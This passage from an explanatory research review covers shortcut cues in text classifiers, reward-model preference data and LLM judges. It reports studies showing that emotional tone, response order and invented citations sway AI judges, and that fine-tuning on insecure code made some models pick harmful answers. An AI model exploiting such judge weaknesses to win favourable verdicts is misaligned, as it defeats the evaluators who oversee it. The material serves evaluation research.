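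Some research, mostly on images, suggested that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite for text. They first trained two small networks on artificial numerical data, one generative and one discriminative, of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters). A cue agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples, and the generative network had the lower worst-group accuracy. Kasa and colleagues explain that a generative classifier has to model everything in the input, including the cue, while a discriminative one can ignore whatever isn't needed to predict the label.

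They then rewrote SST-2 reviews so that 90% of the positive ones were in young people's internet slang and 90% of the negative ones in Shakespearean English. On test reviews with randomly assigned styles, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2.

The third experiment used the Civil Comments data. It included a mixed design, called pseudo-generative, in which the network learns to predict both the text and the label but outputs the label in one step after the text. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

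| Classifier | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, generative | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The classifier that scored 0.0% had apparently learned nothing, since its overall accuracy of 88.6% and F1 of 0.833 are exactly what a program would get by calling every comment non-toxic. Its 0.0% is therefore not evidence of a shortcut. The generative design also does worse in the other columns, but BERT and GPT-2 differ in structure and pretraining as well, and each result comes from a single training run.

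A prompted chat model usually processes the text before producing a label, so it most resembles the pseudo-generative design. But Kasa and colleagues did not test prompting, and their largest network is tiny by current standards.

### Cues in preference data

Developers also use language models to evaluate other models' responses. A reward model gives each response a score, often for use in training, while a judge chooses the better of two responses. Both are in effect classifiers, and their gold labels record which response people or a dataset's creators preferred.

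Ravuru and Srivastava used the cue-finding stages of UNMASK to search for cues separately in each of the six parts of RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models.

| Part | Pattern in the response | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | refusal phrase, after a request involving personal information | preferred | 161 |
| Safety | "sorry" or another apology | preferred | 25.5 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | preferred | 22.7 |
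| Focus | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | more than three bullet points | rejected | 6.1 |
| Factuality | section headings | preferred | 2.8 |

The odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals describes the data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model or judge on these patterns, so the ratio is not evidence that any model prefers an apology. A refusal may also be what makes a response to a harmful request better, in which case a good reward model should favour it. A test for a shallow preference for apologies would use requests that a model ought to answer, where an apologetic refusal is the worse response.

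Earlier research found that reward models tend to favour long responses. In the Focus part, the long responses are usually the rejected ones, so a model with that tendency would lose points and one that preferred short responses would gain them. In the sixth part, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

### Do judges respond to such cues?

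In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested judges directly. They took pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, added a cue to one of them or to the instructions, and checked whether the verdict changed. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also sent the original prompts a second time. They measured the effect of a cue by its excess:

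excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repetition

If a cue changes 12% of a judge's verdicts and repetition alone changes 5%, the excess is 7 points. Lukassen and colleagues counted a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval for this excess lay above 5 points.

They tested two models from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Swapping the order of the responses produced an excess of 37 and 21 points for the two older judges, but at most 6 for the newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded responses, whereas all five newer judges marked them down, even when the padded response was the better one.

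Other cues had not become weaker. Rewriting a response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone still changed verdicts, as did adding an invented citation. On questions with a definite answer, the 2026 judges chose the better response 94% to 98% of the time without added cues and 77% to 84% of the time on average with them. Some of the tone effect may be legitimate, since the better responses were better partly because of their clarity, which an emotional rewrite can reduce.

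The same study covers eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose, so they are classifiers in the ordinary sense. Rewriting the better response in an emotional style cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The order of the responses affected all eight models.

Fine-tuning a model to make decisions can apparently add a bias. A claim that most people preferred the worse response produced an excess of 6 points for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 points for two decision models built on it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effects of the different request format or the missing written explanation.

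The typical decision model avoided responses with invented citations. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse response had the citation, and fell to 41% when the better one did. On a benchmark that put citations only on worse responses, this bias would have looked like an improvement, so a cue has to be tested on both better and worse responses.

The small effect of the identity cues came from adding any note at all. Among the decision models, notes stating that one of the assistants was, for example, female or a refugee had a median excess of 3 points, while a control note stating "software engineer" had a median excess of 4.

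A judge's written explanation cannot replace these tests. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added statements about a response's source, date or author to prompts for several judges, including GPT-4o. The judges often changed their verdicts without mentioning the added information. The shifts were largest for creative writing, where there is no factual answer to check against.

Lukassen and colleagues did not test reward models. Five of their nine basic tests change the order of the responses or refer to them by label, so they don't apply to a model that scores each response on its own. Comparing a response's score before and after an edit would still test the effects of length, tone and citations.

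### Do stronger models rely less on cues?

Newer or larger models rely less on some shallow cues. The order of two responses now has little effect on the best judges, and larger or longer-trained networks relied less on word overlap in the fine-tuning experiments. But reliance has not fallen for every cue. Averaged over all the tests, the excess was 14.0 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and between 8.6 and 11.3 for the five judges of 2026, with GPT-6.1 Sol the highest of the five. In the two years after GPT-4o, therefore, the cues that affected judges changed more than the total size of their effect.

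These comparisons can't isolate the effect of size, because newer models also differ in their training data and methods. When researchers compared sizes within one family, such as Llama 2, the larger model sometimes relied more on the cue.

There is also less evidence for the strongest models. The largest models tested had 12 billion parameters in the experiments on users' opinions, 8 billion in those on gender in discharge summaries, and 13 billion in those on trigger words in prompt examples, which used models from before 2023. A developer planning to use a current model for such a task would have to run the test again, which takes only a few hundred texts and two versions of each prompt.

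## What do passed and failed tests leave unproved?

A classifier can pass a test and still rely on a shortcut, because the test data may contain the same cue or too few cases to reveal a failure. It can also fail because of a gap in its training data, an unlucky training run or the way someone chose the test examples.

### Does high accuracy on new data rule out shortcuts?

Developers often treat a good score on data from another source as evidence that a model doesn't rely on shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested this assumption for question-answering models, which find the answer to a question within a passage. They took ten models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and ranked them first by accuracy on five other datasets, then by reliance on five known shortcuts.

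A model that follows these shortcuts prefers an answer that is near words from the question, shares words with it, shares rare words with it, has a typical length, or is the first entity of the right type (such as the first person named, for a "who" question). For each shortcut, the researchers split SQuAD's validation questions into those it can solve and those it can't, and measured reliance as the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups. A fall from 90% to 81% therefore counts as a 10% drop.

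To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ten models form 45 pairs. If two rankings put 40 pairs in the same order and 5 in opposite orders, τ is 35/45, or 0.78. A τ of about 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other. The table shows how well the accuracy ranking on each dataset matched the ranking by average reliance on the shortcuts. The last column comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts.

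| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average drop after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

(Štefánik and colleagues also print slightly higher values of τ for two datasets, 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA.)

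Accuracy on SearchQA or NaturalQuestions was a worse guide to shortcut reliance than accuracy on SQuAD's own validation set. But τ is imprecise with only ten models. For two unrelated rankings, it would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The results for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are therefore compatible with no relationship, and the differences among the top four datasets are too small to rank them.

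Even a high τ doesn't guarantee that the most accurate model is the right choice. T5-large had the highest accuracy on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average drop was 4.7%, compared with 3.6% for the large version of ELECTRA, which had tied for first on SQuAD. The average also doesn't show differences between shortcuts. Answer length caused the largest drops, between 10% and 17%, but the ranking of models on that shortcut had a τ of at most 0.29 with the accuracy ranking on any dataset.

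### Why the new data can miss a shortcut

Štefánik and colleagues attribute this partly to shortcuts that the datasets share. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on the shortcuts about five times as much as models trained on SQuAD. If a shortcut works on both the original and the new data, a model that uses it will do well on both.

Shared shortcuts can't explain the whole pattern. The model trained on TriviaQA was among the most reliant on shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for revealing that reliance in other models. The model trained on NaturalQuestions was about as reliant as the one trained on SQuAD, but NaturalQuestions was the worst dataset for revealing reliance in others. The researchers suspect that unusual formatting also matters, such as the separators between sections of text in SearchQA. If so, a model's score may depend mostly on how well it handles the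 format.

The values of τ come from models that select words from a passage, so they don't apply to text classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. The problem of shared shortcuts still affects text classifiers, for example through the writing habits common to both of MNLI's test sets.

A study of natural language inference also gives reason to doubt that success on one new dataset predicts success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models from the OPT and OLMo 2 families on small samples of MNLI or SNLI. They measured accuracy on the original task and on seven other datasets at several points during training.

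As a model learns the task, its accuracy on any two new datasets tends to rise together. To remove this effect, they predicted each score from the model's in-distribution accuracy at that point and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If a model with 85% accuracy on MNLI would normally score 60% on HANS but scores 65%, the difference is +5 points. They then checked whether a model that did better than predicted on one dataset also did so on another.

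Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Results on the same two datasets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations stronger. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, where guessing gives 50%. The models were trained on at most 128 examples, so training on a full dataset might give steadier results. The researchers also didn't measure reliance on shortcuts directly.

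### How much can a small test suite establish?

The investigator at least knows which cues a purpose-written suite covers. But as Röttger and colleagues point out, passing one of HateCheck's tests shows only that a detector lacks a particular weakness. A detector that correctly handles "No immigrant deserves to die" may still fail on other forms of negation, or on sarcasm, which the suite doesn't test.

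The number of cases limits what a pass can establish even for the weakness under test. If a classifier fails on a share p of such texts, it will pass n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Cases, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
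|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 189 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

HateCheck has 30 to 189 cases per function. Even if a detector passes them all, its failure rate on that function could be as high as 10% with 30 cases or 2% with 189. This upper limit is higher when cases share templates. A test with 140 cases may consist of 20 templates, each filled in with seven groups. If a detector gives the same answer for every group, the test has only 20 independent cases, and the limit rises from about 2% to 14%.

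A small suite will also often miss rare failures. A classifier that fails on 2% of texts has a 36% chance of passing every case in a suite of 50. An investigator needs about 300 independent cases to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 1% of texts.

Comparing two classifiers on a small suite is just as uncertain. Suppose one passes all 50 cases and the other fails three. If they were equally good, each of the three disagreements would be equally likely to favour either classifier, and all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time.

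These calculations also treat the cases as a random sample of real texts, which purpose-written cases are not.

### Is the problem in the model or in its training data?

A classifier can fail a test because the grammar is unfamiliar, the test uses a different definition of the label or an edit is faulty. Even when the classifier has the weakness, the failure doesn't show why. Röttger and colleagues note that their two BERT detectors had the same design but performed differently on HateCheck, which suggests that the training data mattered. But a failure could also mean that the classifier's design can't represent the distinction it needs.

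Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to distinguish between these explanations. The investigator takes a model that fails on a challenge set, trains it further on a small number of examples from that set, and tests it on held-out examples from both the challenge set and the original dataset. There are three clear outcomes.

| Result of the extra training | Likely explanation |
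|---|---|
| High accuracy on both test sets | The original training data lacked such examples |
| Little change on either test set | This type of model has difficulty with such texts |
| Lower accuracy on the original test set | The two datasets conflict, for example in their cues or their proportions of labels |

They tried this on networks older than BERT, with challenge sets made from MNLI. One set added the irrelevant phrase "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and another added "and false is not true", which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. A network called ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, to recover more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost on each set. Its accuracy on ordinary examples stayed high.

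Extra training hardly helped with misspelled words, even for a version of ESIM that processed individual letters. It also made little difference on premises with added padding, but ESIM had lost only 2.5 points there to begin with.

Training ESIM on 100 examples from a challenge set about numbers closed the whole gap but reduced its accuracy on MNLI. ESIM can't have learned arithmetic from so few examples. The challenge set had cues of its own. About 35% of its hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. Three simple rules scored over 80%.

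A similar problem occurred with Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. Training on 400 such examples closed more than 60% of the gap for one reading-comprehension model but lowered its score on the original questions. The model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence.

The method doesn't work if nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, because a model can then succeed by always predicting that label. Even if ESIM recovers after training on 100 examples that end in "and false is not true", it may have learned to disregard that phrase without learning anything about other negations. If a model doesn't improve, a different model might, or the same model might with more examples.

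*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) trained RoBERTa-large on 100 to 300 edited examples of inference from tables. The model improved on the edited examples but got worse on the original test sets.

### Different results from the same training procedure

Two models with the same design, training data and test accuracy can still differ greatly in how much they rely on a shortcut. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

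| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, all pairs where the overlap rule fails | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive premise | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS, all pairs where the subsequence rule fails | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, all pairs where the constituent rule fails | 3% | 13% | 24% |

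MNLI accuracy varied by just over one point across runs, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. Yet some runs always predicted entailment for pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", while the best run rejected entailment for about two thirds of them. Other failures hardly depended on the run, and none of the 100 models could handle the passive pairs.

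Later analysis suggests that the runs reached distinct kinds of solution. Training is like searching for a low point in a landscape where height represents the loss. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the runs that did relatively well on misleading overlap and those that did badly ended up in separate basins of this landscape.

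The variation makes it risky to compare training methods using a single run of each. The standard deviation on the misleading overlap pairs was 12 points, so the difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of √2 × 12, or about 17 points. Averaging five runs of each method reduces this to about 8 points. The best ordinary run scored 55%, about the same as the 54.3% that Ravuru and Srivastava reported for BERT after training it to discount cues, so one run at that level would be weak evidence that a method works.

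Training runs can score differently on a test set without differing in ability. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase dataset. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points over all possible examples of the same kind. Most of its variation therefore came from which examples happened to be in the test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences between runs.

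Accuracy varies between runs much more on some tasks than on others. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the standard deviation of accuracy over five runs was about 4.3 points on RTE, a small inference dataset, and about 0.3 points on a large set of duplicate questions.

McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained BERT weights and suspected that repeating the pretraining would produce even more variation. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) supports the idea that the starting weights matter. It applied the same fine-tuning to versions of a language model saved at different stages of pretraining. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some versions more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely.

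A developer therefore has to test the exact model that will be used. If the developer retrains it, even on the same data, the earlier test results no longer apply. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about a design or a dataset needs to test models from several training runs and should report the range of results.

### Do researchers read too much into failures?

Bowman (2021), who led the creation of SNLI, argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers often make language models seem less capable than they are. Bowman has two main complaints about how researchers use failed tests.

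Some papers cite failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. Adversarial SQuAD is the main example. The best model in the original 2017 study scored 39 out of 100 on one version of the test. Two years later XLNet scored 69, with about half the error rate, but papers continued to cite the 2017 result as evidence of a weakness in neural networks in general. Bowman looked at ten randomly chosen analysis papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT.

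The other complaint is about test sets made from examples that a particular model gets wrong. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on 10,000 texts, and its 100 errors become a test set. The classifier will score 0% on this set, while a worse classifier, with 95% accuracy and unrelated errors, would score about 95%. Collecting a careful person's errors in the same way could produce a test on which that person scores 0%, because annotators sometimes disagree about the right label. Bowman concludes that the absolute score on such a set is meaningless as a measure of ability. This applies to ANLI, whose writers tried to mislead a model, so accuracy below 40% on ANLI doesn't mean that a classifier fails on most difficult sentence pairs.

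HANS contains pairs written to contradict three rules rather than pairs collected from a model's errors, but it is still designed to make a certain kind of model fail. Bowman asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current models, and whether someone set up the test to trick that model or a similar one.

Bowman's reasons are partly practical. A company that sees its system working well will have little reason to trust researchers who describe it as incapable, and may ignore their accurate warnings about bias. But Bowman also accepts that exaggerated claims of success cause harm, and sees no reason to expect larger models to solve the problem of bias.

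Evidence from newer models supports both sides. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters on widely used combinations of training and test data. For 14 combinations, at least one model scored over 90% on the original data and lost no more than 3 points on the new data. They recommend no longer using these combinations to study robustness, which fits Bowman's view that some well-known weaknesses are out of date.

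Other weaknesses remained. All 19 models were more than 89% accurate at recognising duplicate questions, but they were much less accurate on the CheckList tests for the same task, with one small model scoring 51%. On seven of the 53 tests, no model scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off. On HANS, the best models reached 98.9% on the overlap pairs but only about 70% on those for each of the other two rules.

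*Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about large language models, adds that prompting has introduced new weaknesses. A model's answers can change with the format of the prompt or the choice of examples in it.

The models in Gupta and colleagues' study are several generations old, so Bowman's warning also applies to their failures. But the HANS scores from 2026 and the effect of tone on the newest judges show that some weaknesses have persisted.

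The age of a result matters less to a developer who can rerun the test. If a moderation system mislabels most of the counter speech in a test suite, it has that weakness, whatever the purpose of the test. The result doesn't show that other models share the weakness.

### Does training on the tests fix the problem?

A classifier that fails a test can be trained on similar cases, but it may learn only the patterns of that test suite, as BERT partly did with the HANS templates. Testing it on kinds of cases left out of the extra training shows how far the improvement extends.

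In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) took BERT models trained on one of two collections of tweets and trained them further on parts of HateCheck. HateCheck groups its 29 functions into 11 classes. The negation class, for instance, contains both negated hateful statements, which are harmless, and negated positive statements, which are hateful.

| What they left out of the extra training | Effect on accuracy for the omitted cases |
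|---|---|
| One group of people, such as Muslims | clear improvement |
| One function, such as negated hateful statements | clear improvement |
| A whole class, such as negation | slight fall, within the range of chance |

The models generalised to new groups and to closely related functions, but not to different kinds of language. The improvement for new groups is less surprising, because the training data included the same templates with other groups' names.

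The extra training also made the models worse on real tweets. One harmless tweet asked for a scholarship, with spaces between the letters of each word. Before the extra training, BERT gave it a 98.5% probability of being non-hateful, and afterwards only 1.4%. In HateCheck, every text with added spaces between letters is hateful, so the models had apparently learned the spacing as a new cue. But BERT also became much more likely to recognise a hateful tweet about men, a group that HateCheck doesn't cover.

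Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) repeated the experiment in a follow-up, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, using the CheckList suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. They combined the pass rate on the tests, a, with the ordinary test score, b, as 2ab/(a + b), an average that is low if either part is low. The table compares ordinary training with training that adds test cases, either afterwards or mixed with the ordinary data. The last three columns give the combined score when the training included every function, left out the function under test, or left out its whole class.

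| Task and training | Ordinary score | Every function included | Function left out | Class left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, ordinary data only | 91.7 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Sentiment, tests afterwards | 82.3 | 90.3 | 86.6 | 81.0 |
| Sentiment, tests mixed in | 91.3 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
| Duplicate questions, ordinary data only | 91.3 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Duplicate questions, tests afterwards | 89.4 | 93.3 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
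| Duplicate questions, tests mixed in | 91.9 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
| Reading comprehension, ordinary data only | 84.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Reading comprehension, tests afterwards | 3.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Reading comprehension, tests mixed in | 85.5 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

When the reading-comprehension model was trained on the tests after its ordinary training, its ordinary score fell from 84.6 to 3.8. Its combined score of 7.3 implies that it still passed around 90% of the tests. On the test suite alone, this nearly useless model would have looked like a great improvement.

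Mixing the tests with ordinary data prevented the collapse, but the reading model's improvement did not carry over to functions left out of training. The model scored 91.4 when trained on every function and 66.5 on functions left out, slightly below the 67.6 of the model that never trained on the tests. In sentiment analysis, by contrast, much of the improvement carried over even to classes of test that the model had not trained on.

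Extra training on test cases can therefore be worthwhile, but the same suite can no longer measure whether it worked. The developer needs kinds of tests that were not used in the training, and ordinary data to reveal any new cues the classifier has picked up.
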